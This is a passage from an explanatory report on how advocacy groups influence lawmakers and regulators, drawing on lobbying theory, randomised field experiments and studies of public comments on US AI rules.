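This model is the most encouraging one for groups whose beneficiaries cannot vote. It predicts that lawmakers will welcome groups that do useful work, even those with no money or voters behind them. It also largely removes the problem of trust, since a lobbyist has little reason to mislead someone who wants the same result. But a group can only subsidize lawmakers who already share its goals, and a group that speaks for wild insects or sentient software may not find any. Rich groups can also afford to provide far more help than poor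 ones. Hall and Deardorff point out that this can tilt a legislature's priorities towards wealthy interests without any member doing anything corrupt.

### Allies or the undecided

The subsidy model implies that a group should usually avoid undecided lawmakers, who may waste its help. Hall and Deardorff make an exception when the lawmaker has only a weak preference, a public vote is coming, and the result is in doubt. They think this combination is uncommon, because many decisions happen in committee or behind the scenes and most members' positions are hard to shift. But Garlick and colleagues report that recent studies have documented lobbyists changing policymakers' positions with information, so it would be too strict to rule out approaching undecided lawmakers.

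Newer models combine the two approaches by treating allies as go-betweens. In Schnakenberg (2017), *Informational Lobbying and Legislative Voting*, gaining access to legislators takes resources, so groups give information to friendly members, who use it to persuade less friendly colleagues. In Awad's model of the same process, closely aligned legislators are more willing to endorse the group's policy, but those who are too closely aligned cannot persuade a majority of their peers, so the keenest supporter is not always the best go-between. A likely reason is that a member who supports every animal welfare bill gives colleagues little information by endorsing one, like the advocate in the earlier calculation whose endorsement moved them only from 40% to 43%.

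Awad (2020), in *Persuasive Lobbying with Allied Legislators*, argues that competition between interest groups forces each group to work through more moderate legislators. Awad and Minaudier (2022), in *Friendly Lobbying under Time Pressure*, find that lobbyists also work through more moderate legislators when a legislature can research a question itself, because they then have to supply their information quickly. A group with a small staff might therefore ask its most committed ally to develop a bill and a respected moderate to argue for it.

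That plan assumes the group knows who its allies are, but speeches and voting records can mislead. *Learning by Lobbying* (Awad, Judd and Riquelme, 2025) models groups that identify allies by making offers and watching how politicians respond. Politicians know their responses reveal something, so even a real ally may act reluctant in order to get better terms later. The model predicts that groups will approach new members in more varied ways than they approach veterans. A small group could start with a minor request, such as asking a new member to put a question to a minister, before relying on that member for its main bill. What it learns is most useful if it will still be lobbying the same person years later.

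### Quiet work or publicity

The models also differ on whether a group should want public attention. In Denzau and Munger's model, groups gain most where voters do not care, so publicity can only make a policy that voters would dislike harder to win. Hall and Deardorff see more uses for publicity, such as a campaign that teaches parents how air pollution harms children with asthma. A lawmaker who already favours clean air will then work harder for it, because there is more credit to claim. A firm opponent may keep voting against it but do less to obstruct it, and a lawmaker near the middle may change sides.

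*Changing Minds* describes how publicity defeated a quiet campaign for a Californian ballot measure in 1994. The tobacco company Philip Morris promoted Proposition 188, which would have overridden 85 local rules on smoke-free workplaces and 96 on smoke-free restaurants. Its campaigners presented the measure as a restriction on smoking and relied on targeted mail. Polls found that many people who disliked smoking supported it by mistake. A health foundation then gave $4 million to a public relations non-profit, which ran advertisements listing the main funders on each side without taking a position. Voters rejected the measure by 71% to 29%, although the tobacco industry had reportedly spent $18 million.

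One case cannot show how much of that margin came from the advertisements, and voters, not legislators, made the decision. Still, it fits the rule that publicity helps the side voters would favour if they understood the question. If so, groups that warn of human extinction from AI have good reason to seek attention, while advocates of legal rights for AI have reason to avoid it, because the idea had little support in Brakel's poll. Access to medicines for rare, extreme pain may fall between the two, since most people have never thought about it and a health committee might act without much public interest.

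*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes research by Schiff on AI, social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI's economic effects influenced what members of Congress attended to, but public attention to its ethics did not. A group worried about the suffering of AI systems could therefore win a large online audience without having any effect on Congress.

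### Why nothing happens for years and then a law passes

The models so far concern one bill at a time and do not explain why a proposal can stall for a decade and then become law within months. The political scientist John Kingdon explained this with three "streams" that usually run separately: officials come to see something as a problem, experts develop solutions, and elections or changes in public mood alter what politicians are willing to do. A law becomes possible when the three come together, during a short period called a policy window.

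A crisis, a new government or a new way of describing a problem can open a policy window. According to the Commons Library, an online collection of resources for campaigners, windows close when the crisis passes, a key official leaves, people believe the problem has gone, or no single solution emerges. Groups have little time to write a proposal once an issue gets attention, so they need one ready beforehand. Signé cites work by Birkland showing that a disaster's effect on policy depends on how clear its causes are, whether the public was already interested, and whether organised groups can respond.

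Getting a problem onto the agenda also doesn't guarantee a law. Later versions of Kingdon's theory separate the window in which politicians take up a problem from the window in which they decide on a law. Vetoes and the number of seats each party holds matter more in the second window. California's first AI safety bill failed at this stage, when the governor vetoed it.

Baumgartner and Jones explain the long periods of little policy change differently. In their theory, a small circle often holds a "policy monopoly", controlling both how people describe an issue and who takes part in decisions about it. For example, a farm ministry and egg producers might treat hen housing purely as a matter of production costs. Policy hardly changes until outsiders gain access, and then it can change abruptly. Groups can speed this up by "venue shopping", which means taking the issue to a more sympathetic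 forum, such as a court or a state legislature. This theory gives a group reason to try to break up the monopoly that excludes it, while Kingdon's puts more emphasis on being ready when an opportunity comes.

Both theories make short campaigns hard to judge. Suppose a window has a 10% chance of opening in any year, and preparation raises the chance of passing a law during a window from 10% to 50%. Preparation then adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a law each year (0.1 × 0.4). Yet the chance that no window opens is 59% over five years (0.9⁵) and 35% over ten. A funder who stopped after five years without a law would often end useful work.

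Even an ineffective group can say indefinitely that it is waiting for a policy window to open. Critics of Kingdon's theory say that it describes past events better than it predicts new ones. Signé reports that Cairney and Zahariadis tried to make it testable by identifying signs to look for in advance: a solution that is technically workable and affordable, a fit with prevailing values and the national mood, and little organised opposition. A funder can ask a group to show progress on some of these before the window opens.

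## Field experiments on lawmakers

It is hard to tell from ordinary lobbying whether information changes lawmakers' minds, because groups mostly approach lawmakers who already lean their way. Those lawmakers would support the groups' bills more often than others even if the lobbying had no effect. Field experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which lawmakers a group contacts, so that both the contacted and uncontacted lawmakers include friendly and hostile members.

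Researchers usually count every lawmaker they tried to reach, including those who cancelled the meeting or never opened the email, because those who respond may have been more interested from the start. They also tend to measure outcomes within weeks or months, such as whether a lawmaker cosponsors a bill (publicly signs on as a supporter).

### Briefings from a neutral source

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, reports an experiment in the lower house of an unnamed Southern state. A staffer offered 76 legislators private briefings on behalf of the chamber's Veterans Caucus. The briefings covered four of the session's 16 bills to help veterans, chosen at random for each legislator. The staffer explained the problem each bill addressed, its cost and its changes to state law, left a printed summary, and made clear that the caucus had endorsed none of the bills.

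This gave Zelizer 1,216 pairings of a legislator with a bill, 304 of them with a briefing. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had a briefing on and 8.1% of the others. Adjusting for each bill's popularity and each legislator's habits reduces the gap from 5.4 percentage points to 5.0, which is still an increase of more than 60% over the 8.1% rate without a briefing.

Legislators seem to have learned something from the content of the briefings, not just that a bill existed. Zelizer checked this by looking at the six bills that reached the floor, which members would have heard of anyway. Briefings raised cosponsorship by 5.8 points on those bills and by 5.2 points on the rest. One bill also contained a serious drafting error, which its sponsor corrected only after the briefings. Legislators who had heard the staffer explain the faulty version were about 17 points less likely to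 vote for the corrected one. Zelizer warns against relying on a single bill chosen after the fact, but the result suggests that the briefings did more than generate goodwill.

The briefings worked best on legislators who often cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills. At the average level of agreement with the sponsor, a briefing raised the rate of cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%. Legislators who rarely agreed with the sponsor hardly responded. Signalling models predict this pattern, because lawmakers have more reason to trust information from people with similar aims. An animal welfare group that briefs a whole committee may therefore make its allies more active without winning over any opponents.

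The conditions were unusually good for a briefing. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the house had no veterans committee, so legislators had few other places to learn about these bills. A group working on an obscure subject, such as access to medicines for cluster headaches, might find legislators similarly short of information, but the public would probably feel less affection for the people it wants to help than for veterans.

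### The same facts from a lobbyist

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) describes four experiments with three lobbyists, the first in a Southern legislature and the others in a Northeastern one. All three lobbyists knew their legislature well and were working on bills that they or their clients cared about.

| Experiment | Who gave the information, and how | Legislators and proposals | Measure of support | Support without the information | Support with it |
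|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (March 2016) | Citizen advocate, in person | 81 legislators, 16 veterans bills | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| 1 (March 2016) | Legislative staffer, in person | Same | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| 2 (May 2016) | A college's own lobbyist, by email | 210 legislators, 2 budget items | Tweeting in favour | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 3 (January 2017) | Same lobbyist, by email and post | 206 legislators, 2 budget items | Tweeting in favour | 3.4% | 2.4% |
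| 4 (March 2018) | President of a colleges' association, by email | 196 legislators, 1 education bill | Tweeting in favour | 0% | 0% |

The advocate in the first experiment was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who had interviewed legislators on his own public-access television show. He met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list. After he explained a bill to them, they cosponsored it slightly less often than legislators cosponsored bills without a briefing.

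More than half of the gap between the staffer's 26.7% and 16.3% came from chance. Two of the 16 bills were already popular, and the staffer happened to draw more than a proportional share of them. An uneven draw like this can raise average support even if briefings have no effect. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of legislators cosponsor each of the two popular bills and 10% cosponsor each of the other 14, with or without a briefing. Average support is then 0.125 × 60 + 0.875 × 10 = 16.25%. If popular bills make up a quarter of the staffer's draw instead of an eighth, average support there is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 10 = 22.5%.

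Comparing legislators on the same bill removes this luck, and the staffer's briefings then raise support by an estimated 4.0 points. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance across repeated experiments, is 3.1 points. The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so the briefings could have changed support by anything from a 2-point fall to a 10-point rise. For the advocate, the adjusted estimate is a fall of 1.2 points, with a standard error of 2.1. The estimates for the two messengers differ by about 5 points, and chance could account for the whole difference.

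Camp and colleagues conclude that information can influence legislators, but that legislators are cautious when it comes from lobbyists. Their experiment only weakly supports the claim about staffers, and Zelizer's earlier trial is better evidence for it. The two experiments are not fully independent, because the same staffer gave the briefings in both. In an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, Zelizer says he held the earlier meetings himself, so the neutral staffer appears to have been the researcher. Legislators may trust nonpartisan staff more than advocates, as Camp and colleagues suggest, or they may have responded to one person who was good at explaining bills.

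In the second and third experiments, every legislator received a request to tweet in support of two state budget items, but only some received a one-page research sheet with it. The percentages in the table represent only six tweets without the sheet and three with it in 2016, and seven without it and five with it in 2017. The results rule out the 12-point effect that Camp and colleagues looked for based on earlier research, but not a rise of about one point, which would be a large relative gain when only 3% tweet without the sheet.

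The fourth experiment was even less informative. Nobody in either group tweeted, and when the measured act is that rare, even a useful email can fail to produce a measurable difference. Dozens of colleges also met legislators about student aid at an "Advocacy Day" organised by the same association, so the legislators who did not get the president's email could have heard much the same case there.

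These trials also left out some of the most powerful legislators. In the second, the researchers excluded certain party leaders because the lobbyist needed to contact them regardless of the random assignment. The fourth excluded the leaders of the chambers and of key committees. Hall and Deardorff's theory of legislative subsidy implies that helping such legislators matters most. The bills' texts were also largely final when the lobbyists made contact, as Camp and colleagues point out, so the results concern late attempts to add supporters. Lobbyists may have more influence when they help a willing lawmaker write the bill.

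### Lobbying over a meal

Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Social Lobbying*, found a much larger effect when lobbyists met legislators away from the office. A California lobbying firm randomly divided the whole state legislature into three groups. It requested meetings with one group in their offices and with another in a local restaurant, and did not contact the third. At each meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator or a staff member to support a state policy and say so on social media.

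*When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' own summary in Good Authority, reports that public support was more than 25 points higher after restaurant meetings than after office meetings or no contact. Camp and colleagues put the effect in the same study at 12 points. The larger figure may describe only legislators who came to a meeting, and the smaller one everyone the firm invited. But that would mean only about half accepted, and the summary describes the acceptance rate as quite high. Even 12 points would be more than twice the effect of Zelizer's briefings, although posting on social media probably commits a legislator to less than cosponsoring a bill does.

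The researchers suggest that people are more relaxed and less often interrupted in a restaurant, and that giving up time outside the office shows that both sides take the subject seriously. The meals had the least effect on legislators whose views were far from the interest group's. The trial tested only one firm's work on one policy, so it would be unwise to expect the same gain elsewhere. But an advocacy group can still try the approach cheaply by suggesting coffee near the legislature instead of a half-hour office meeting.

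### Voters and donors

Legislators may listen more closely to people who can vote them out. The School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan, a non-profit, tested this in 2011 with a bill requiring every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Its callers phoned residents, told them about a student who had died after a hazing assault, and offered to connect them to their legislator's office. Researchers randomly chose which legislators would receive residents' calls, and planned 22, 33 or 65 attempts for each over two weeks. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

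This is one of the most encouraging results for small groups, because the outcome was a vote on a real bill and small groups can afford a few dozen calls. The bill had organised opponents, including at least one conservative Christian group, and some Republicans saw it as a way to promote gay rights. But it was also associated with a victim whose story any parent could understand. Callers asking residents to demand better treatment of farmed fish would probably find fewer people willing to stay on the line.

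Camp and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which phone calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but calls from constituents may have. Together with the Michigan result, this suggests that a group with little time should spend it recruiting constituents to call legislators rather than calling legislators itself. Neither trial measured how quickly the effect wears off as more groups do the same.

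Donors are another group that legislators have reason to please. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Kalla and Broockman, describes an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal American group that wanted Congress to pass a bill banning a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO emailed 191 members of the House of Representatives to request a meeting with about a dozen local supporters. The members all belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill. All the supporters had given to political campaigns, but only a third of the emails, chosen at random, mentioned this. The rest called the supporters "concerned constituents".

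About half the offices granted a meeting whether the email described the attendees as donors or as constituents, but donors met more senior people. They met a member of Congress or a chief of staff in 12.5% of offices (8 of 64), compared with 2.4% (3 of 127) for constituents. With so few of these meetings, the exact size of the donors' advantage is uncertain, but chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred tries. The emails did not claim that anyone had given to the member being contacted. Some offices may have hoped for a future donation, and others may have thought a group that mentioned its donors cared more about the bill.

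The result supports the weaker version of the exchange theory, in which money buys access, but it doesn't show whether access then changes policy. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions among those who had and had not heard about the donations, and Kalla and Broockman consider nine too few to draw any conclusion. Several offices that later cosponsored had never answered the meeting request. A group whose supporters donate to campaigns can still truthfully mention it when asking for a meeting, an option that groups with poorer supporters don't have.

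### Experts who do not lobby

Academics can approach a legislature as issue advocates, who argue for a particular policy, or as honest brokers, who set out a range of options without promoting one. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme that trains researchers to be honest brokers. Its staff first ask a legislator's office what it is working on and what evidence it lacks. They then find academics who know the subject, teach them how to deal with policymakers without lobbying, and arrange the meetings.

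In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested the programme in the US Congress in 2019, focusing on policy on children and families. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to the programme or to a comparison group that received publicly available research materials, and 226 researchers to the programme or to ordinary training in policy work.

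In the first six months, the 96 offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained language about research. Offices in the programme were no more likely than the comparison offices to introduce a bill on the subject, but about 23% more of them introduced one with research language and about 21% fewer introduced one without it. In a survey, their staff rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues than the comparison staff did, but no more valuable for designing policy directly or for defending a position they already held.

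Crowley and colleagues counted a bill if it cited findings or called for more studies, and neither proves that the evidence shaped the policy. The people who developed the programme also ran the trial. Still, changing how an office writes its bills is harder than getting it to accept a meeting, and researchers coded the bills from the public record instead of asking offices how much they had changed.

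The trial also affected the academics. Researchers in the programme kept up their policy work and came to value it more, while those who received only ordinary training did less of it over time and came to see less value in it for their own research. In an earlier pilot, about 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours responding to 79 requests from ten legislators' offices, or less than four hours per request. This excludes the time staff spent finding the researchers and arranging the meetings.

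The programme starts from what an office already wants to work on, so it resembles Hall and Deardorff's free help for allies and has the same limit. An expert on animal pain can use it to improve a slaughterhouse bill that an office is already writing, but not to raise a subject that nobody there has asked about.

### Emails from researchers

Because meetings take time, the same team also tested whether emails could partly replace them. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, randomly divided members of health committees in American state legislatures into two groups. During the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, 3,034 members received up to 75 short emails from researchers, each with a link to a fact sheet and an offer to answer questions. The other 1,016 received none.

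Legislators on the mailing list posted 24% more social media messages that used research language to discuss COVID-19. Scott and colleagues estimate that this amounted to 789 extra posts, or about one for every four legislators over 16 months. About 70% of all legislators in the study never wrote such a post. The software searched for phrases such as "data shows", so it is unknown whether the extra posts were accurate.

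The effect also varied by topic. Legislators on the list used more technical and conceptual language but wrote fewer posts about producing or sharing new research. The paper's abstract reports a 31% fall in these posts, but its results show a ratio of 0.31, which is a 69% fall. Scott and colleagues suggest that legislators who received a steady supply of research may have felt less need to ask for more. If they are right, a group that wants public money for research on AI sentience should avoid giving lawmakers the impression that scientists already have the answers.

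Each mailing led to about two substantial exchanges, such as a request to meet or an invitation to testify. That is a tiny response rate for a list of 3,000 legislators, but the emails cost little to send, and an invitation to testify can be worth more to a small group than hundreds of posts. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* describes four further randomised tests of how to get such emails read. Putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line and choosing recipients by committee helped most often.

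### A trial that changed policy

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, measured what local governments did, while most of these researchers measured what lawmakers said or signed. They worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities, which held a large convention for mayors in 2016. They randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors in the study and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter described the letters, explained the research showing that they increase payment, and handed out a short written summary.

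Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether their town was sending such letters. About 32% of towns in the comparison group were. Attending the session raised the chance that a town sent them by 10 percentage points. The researchers estimated this effect from the random invitations, because mayors who chose to attend may have been keener than the rest. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so an invitation raised the chance by about 3.8 points (0.379 × 10). By that estimate, the organisers had to invite about 26 mayors to get one more town to adopt the policy.

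This is the strongest evidence in the group that supplying information can change what a government does, but the conditions were close to ideal. A Brazilian mayor can order tax letters without the majority vote a legislator would need. The letters are cheap, bring in money and give few people a reason to oppose them. The mayors also heard about them from an organisation they already trusted. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a plain recommendation might have worked as well as the research findings did.

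A second experiment helps address that doubt. The same team asked 764 municipal officials to predict the effect of a programme for young children, then let them spend lottery tickets to see the results of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and gave up more for studies with larger samples. Officials who saw the results generally moved their predictions towards the findings, although about a quarter did not change their predictions. The officials did not give extra weight to findings that confirmed their existing beliefs.

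For suffering-focused groups, these results favour requests that an official can grant alone, with little expense or opposition. A mayor or hospital director who hears good evidence for a cheaper way to relieve pain is in much the same position as the Brazilian mayors. A minister considering a ban on cages is in a different position, because the ban would cost farmers money and provoke their lobby.

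### Stories and facts about AI

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested emails about AI on more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. They ran the experiment with an AI think tank in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release. Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information with a fact sheet. The comparison emails gave only basic background about the think tank and a link to its website. Each type of email came in two versions, one about economic and international competition and one about ethics and society. Every email invited the office to a webinar on AI.

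Emails with expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the background emails, and emails with stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff consider the two equally effective. "Engagement" meant clicking a link to further material, or registering for or attending the webinar. The percentages are relative increases, so if 10 out of every 100 offices had engaged with the background email, about 13 would have engaged with either of the others.

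Legislators of both parties were as interested in emails about the ethics of AI as in emails about its economics, according to Schiff and Schiff. Offices engaged more in states that had not yet passed AI laws and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. The first result seems to conflict with Schiff's finding that public attention to AI ethics did not influence what Congress attended to, but clicking on an email takes much less commitment than putting an issue on the agenda, and the two studies concern different legislatures.

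Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, studied how state legislators responded to messages about public spending on childcare, and found that stories could reduce support for it. So a story that gets an office to open an email about AI might still make the legislator less likely to support the bill it promotes. A group can guard against this by testing whether its messages increase agreement as well as clicks.

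Newer randomised trials of AI advocacy are hard to find, and the 2021 results may no longer hold. In 2021, most state legislators had little reason to have an opinion on AI, so a first email could more easily arouse their curiosity. They now hear about AI from constituents, companies and the news, so another email has far more competition for their attention. Legislators may also have taken sides, in which case Zelizer's results suggest that a briefing has the most effect on those who already agree. ControlAI has briefed many lawmakers since 2021, but it did not choose them at random, so its record cannot replace a randomised trial.

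### From a changed position to a changed law

Most of these trials isolated the effect of a phone call or a briefing but ended before anyone could see whether a law had changed. In a hypothetical chamber of 100 members where a bill needs 51 votes, a campaign that makes every member 12 percentage points more likely to vote yes adds about 12 votes. That changes the result only if the bill would otherwise have received between 39 and 50 votes.

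Many bills also fail before the whole chamber votes. Ten of the 16 veterans bills in Zelizer's trial never reached the floor, typically because of their cost. Only one of the six that did received any votes against it. More cosponsors might have helped a little, but the main obstacles were usually the committee stage and the state budget, so an advocate would have done better to find a cheaper version of the bill.

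Most of the proposals were also small and fairly popular. None of these trials tested briefings on a law that threatened a rich industry, and Camp and colleagues found no lobbying on the veterans bills outside their experiment. On a contested bill, opponents can visit the same lawmakers a day later, which may erase the effect of the first visit. Party leaders may also pressure members they would leave alone on a minor bill.

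Contact with some lawmakers can also influence others. Zelizer found evidence that briefings affected recipients' colleagues, and Scott and colleagues suspect the same of their emails, since legislators share buildings, committees and sometimes staff. This would help a group that wants to work through a few respected legislators, but if legislators in the comparison group learn the same facts second-hand, a trial will understate the true effect.

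National legislatures are also small for this kind of research. Researchers need about 680 lawmakers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 10% to 15%, if they measure each lawmaker once. Each group would be larger than the US Congress or the House of Commons. Zelizer dealt with this by using 16 bills at once, and others used state legislators or mayors, but an advocacy group with a single national bill cannot do either.

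An advocacy group can still learn something by randomising the order of its work. If it plans to brief 200 lawmakers over two months, it can randomly choose which 100 to brief first, then compare the two halves before the second month begins. With so few lawmakers, it could detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 10% to 25%. But randomising the order costs almost nothing, and every lawmaker still gets a briefing.

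## Lobbying records, public comments and surveys

Most field experiments on lawmakers have tested small, popular proposals over a few weeks or months. Lobbying records also cover large, bitter disputes where nobody could randomise the lobbying, and researchers can use them to follow those disputes for years. But groups choose what to lobby on, so the issues they lobby hardest may have differed from the rest before any lobbying began.

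### Ninety-eight issues over four years

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, studied a random sample of the issues that lobbyists in Washington were working on. Many other accounts of lobbying start from a scandal or a famous law, which makes lobbyists look more powerful than they usually are. The researchers picked organisations from the disclosure reports that American law requires, giving the most active organisations the best chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist on each organisation's staff to name the last federal issue he or she had dealt with. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, ranging from trade with China to payments for social workers who treat patients in nursing homes.

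The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years. They divided the participants into 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. About 40% of these advocates were government officials.

Policy stayed the same on almost seven in ten issues for the first two years, and was still the same on about six in ten after four years. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot, as Baumgartner and Jones's theory of policy monopolies would predict. Lobbying went on for at least six years on 62 of the 98 issues. For example, a bill to fund hearing tests for newborns circulated in Congress for a decade before a programme passed as part of a larger law. The first result was 22 grants to states of roughly $150,000 each.

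Many of the lobbyists were defending the existing policy and got what they wanted when it stayed in place, so these figures do not mean that lobbyists failed 60% of the time.

Money predicted success surprisingly badly. Baumgartner and colleagues correlated each organisation's success with its lobbying spending, campaign contributions, membership and other resources. None of the correlations reached 0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero means that two things show no tendency to rise or fall together. Across the issues they studied, the side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side that gave more to election campaigns won 47%.

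Government allies mattered somewhat more. Having more allies at the level of committee chairs or senior department officials correlated with success at 0.15 to 0.18 on three of the four measures. This fits Hall and Deardorff's advice to help powerful allies, although a committee chair may also join a side because it is already winning.

The link between money and lobbying success is weak partly because rich and poor groups often want the same thing. Drug companies and AIDS activists usually fight over prices, but they lobbied together for federal money to buy medicines for people without adequate insurance. Each company paid $5,000 towards the costs and each activist group paid $500, and the coalition won extra funding. Small groups can therefore do well by finding an issue on which a wealthy opponent agrees with them.

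Another reason is that well-funded campaigns tend to provoke well-funded opposition. But even a rich coalition with no organised opponents can lose. Telephone companies recruited nearly 100 groups to campaign against a 3% federal tax on phone calls, but failed to get it abolished. The economy had weakened, and Congress lost interest in tax cuts that were not part of the president's plans.

On twelve issues, the side that wanted change had far more resources than its opponents. Policy changed on five of them, about the same rate as in the whole sample. Baumgartner and colleagues still conclude that the richer side tends to win when the imbalance is large, but such imbalances were too rare in their sample to settle the question.

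### How a correlation can mislead

Lobbying money may still have an effect despite these numbers. Groups consider their chances and their rivals' plans when deciding how much to spend, which can hide a real effect or create a false one.

Suppose heavy lobbying always adds 10 percentage points to a group's chance of winning, and groups lobby heavily only on issues where they would otherwise have a 40% chance. On issues where they already have a 50% chance, they lobby little. They then win 50% of the time on both kinds of issue, so lobbying and success are uncorrelated even though lobbying works.

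Now suppose lobbying has no effect, but groups prefer to join campaigns that are going well. They lobby heavily on issues where they have a 60% chance of winning and ignore those where they have a 40% chance. Heavy lobbying would then seem to raise the chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

Some groups lobby when they fear losing, and others when they expect to win. A researcher can adjust for differences that appear in the records, such as which party controls the legislature, but not for a lobbyist's private judgement that a bill will fail.

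Lobbying is also spread very unevenly across issues. In *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, Baumgartner and Leech (2001) examined 137 issues and found that the busiest 5% attracted more than 45% of all lobbying, while the half with the least lobbying attracted less than 3%. Studies of famous bills may therefore reveal little about a request that only two or three groups care about, such as a change to the rules on medicines for cluster headaches.

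### Bills in three state legislatures

Federal disclosure reports do not show which side of a bill a group is on, but records in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin do. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) uses these state records to compare lobbying with what happened to each bill. Lobbying predicted the outcome, especially when groups opposed the bill.

Butler and Miller also looked at how this might work and found that lobbying did not win the votes of members of the committee handling a bill, but strongly predicted which bills reached the legislature's agenda. This matches Zelizer's experience with veterans bills, most of which never reached the floor. A group that counts only votes could miss the stage at which its bill is most likely to fail, and it may do better to lobby the people who decide what the legislature will consider.

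Here too, the results depend on which bills groups choose to oppose. The records understate the effect of opposition if groups oppose only the bills that look likely to pass, and overstate it if groups join the opposition to bills that are already failing.

### Which conclusions are well supported

Some researchers try to isolate the effect of lobbying by finding something that changes how much a group lobbies but should not otherwise affect the result. Goldstein and You (2017) used direct flights to Washington, which make it easier for American cities to lobby there. They estimated that a 10% increase in a city's lobbying spending increased its earmarks, money Congress reserves for particular local projects, by about 10%. The method fails if flights help cities win earmarks in some other way, such as by making legislators more familiar with those cities.

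The table grades five common conclusions about informational lobbying, which works by supplying facts and arguments.

| Conclusion | Support | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Information from lobbyists can change policy | Fairly strong: field experiments, and studies such as Goldstein and You's | Researchers seldom publish studies that find no effect, so the size is unknown |
| Richer groups are not generally more likely to win | Moderate: the random sample of 98 issues | Groups choose where to spend, which can hide an effect |
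| Blocking a proposal is easier than passing one | Strong as a pattern: it appears in both Congress and the states | Most proposals fail anyway, so opponents often win without doing much |
| Lobbying works better when the public is not paying attention | Moderate: theory and several older reviews | Policy was about as likely to change on prominent issues as on obscure ones in the 98-issue sample |
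| The side that lobbies more has a slight advantage | Thin: a few very uneven contests | Groups may join the side that is already winning |

The third conclusion has better support than the stronger claim advocates sometimes draw from it, that a dollar spent opposing a law achieves more than a dollar spent promoting one. If 90% of bills fail without any lobbying, an opponent who does nothing gets the result they want nine times out of ten, and the records alone cannot show how much active opposition would add.

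Most of this research also concerns the United States, and some of the most careful studies examine cities or universities seeking money for themselves. Few people lose much when a city receives a grant, so the same methods may not work for a group that wants to ban cages for hens or restrict a profitable AI product.

### Who supplies evidence on AI rules

Legislatures leave many details to government agencies. In the United States, an agency that wants to make a rule generally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them before it decides. Agencies also ask for comments while they are still gathering information. A docket is the file that holds a proposal or request and the comments on it.

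In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 40 federal dockets on AI. After setting aside duplicates and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, they had 2,664 comments. They then used language models to extract every source the comments cited, and checked samples of the results by hand.

Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, though more than individuals did. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies gave between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, and civil society groups cited every type of source, including research, law, government documents and websites, at least twice as often.

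Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies are writing informally and leaving the legal argument to their associations. An advocacy group that reads only the companies' own comments could therefore underestimate the case against its position.

These results count against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence in public comments. Companies can still influence regulators through private meetings, the press and testimony. They may also describe their own products from experience, which is useful to a regulator but does not count as a citation.

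Organisations of every kind commonly cited their own work. Just 38 commenters, 13 of them civil society groups, made 55% of all self-citations. A regulator who reads several comments from one of these groups may see a long list of references, most of them to the group's own work.

Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any of this evidence influenced a rule. Many of the dockets have not led to regulation, so there is often no outcome to compare. The researchers also did not examine how each commenter used a source, and a citation can support a claim, dispute it or add nothing to it.

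### Honest brokers and issue advocates

The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes issue advocates, who argue for one policy, from honest brokers, who set out several. He also describes science arbiters, who answer factual questions without comparing policies.

Suppose an agency asks how it should oversee the testing of powerful AI models. An issue advocate might argue for licences. An honest broker would compare licences with compulsory testing, voluntary reporting and no new rules, including the costs of each. A science arbiter would explain how reliably current tests detect dangerous abilities.

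Tran and colleagues use citation patterns to match these roles to types of organisation. They describe civil society groups as honest brokers, because these groups draw on many kinds of source. They describe businesses as issue advocates and place universities closer to science arbiters. But the number and variety of citations are poor evidence of a role. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, could cite research, statutes and news reports that all support a ban, and it would still be an issue advocate. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not record which policies a comment endorses.

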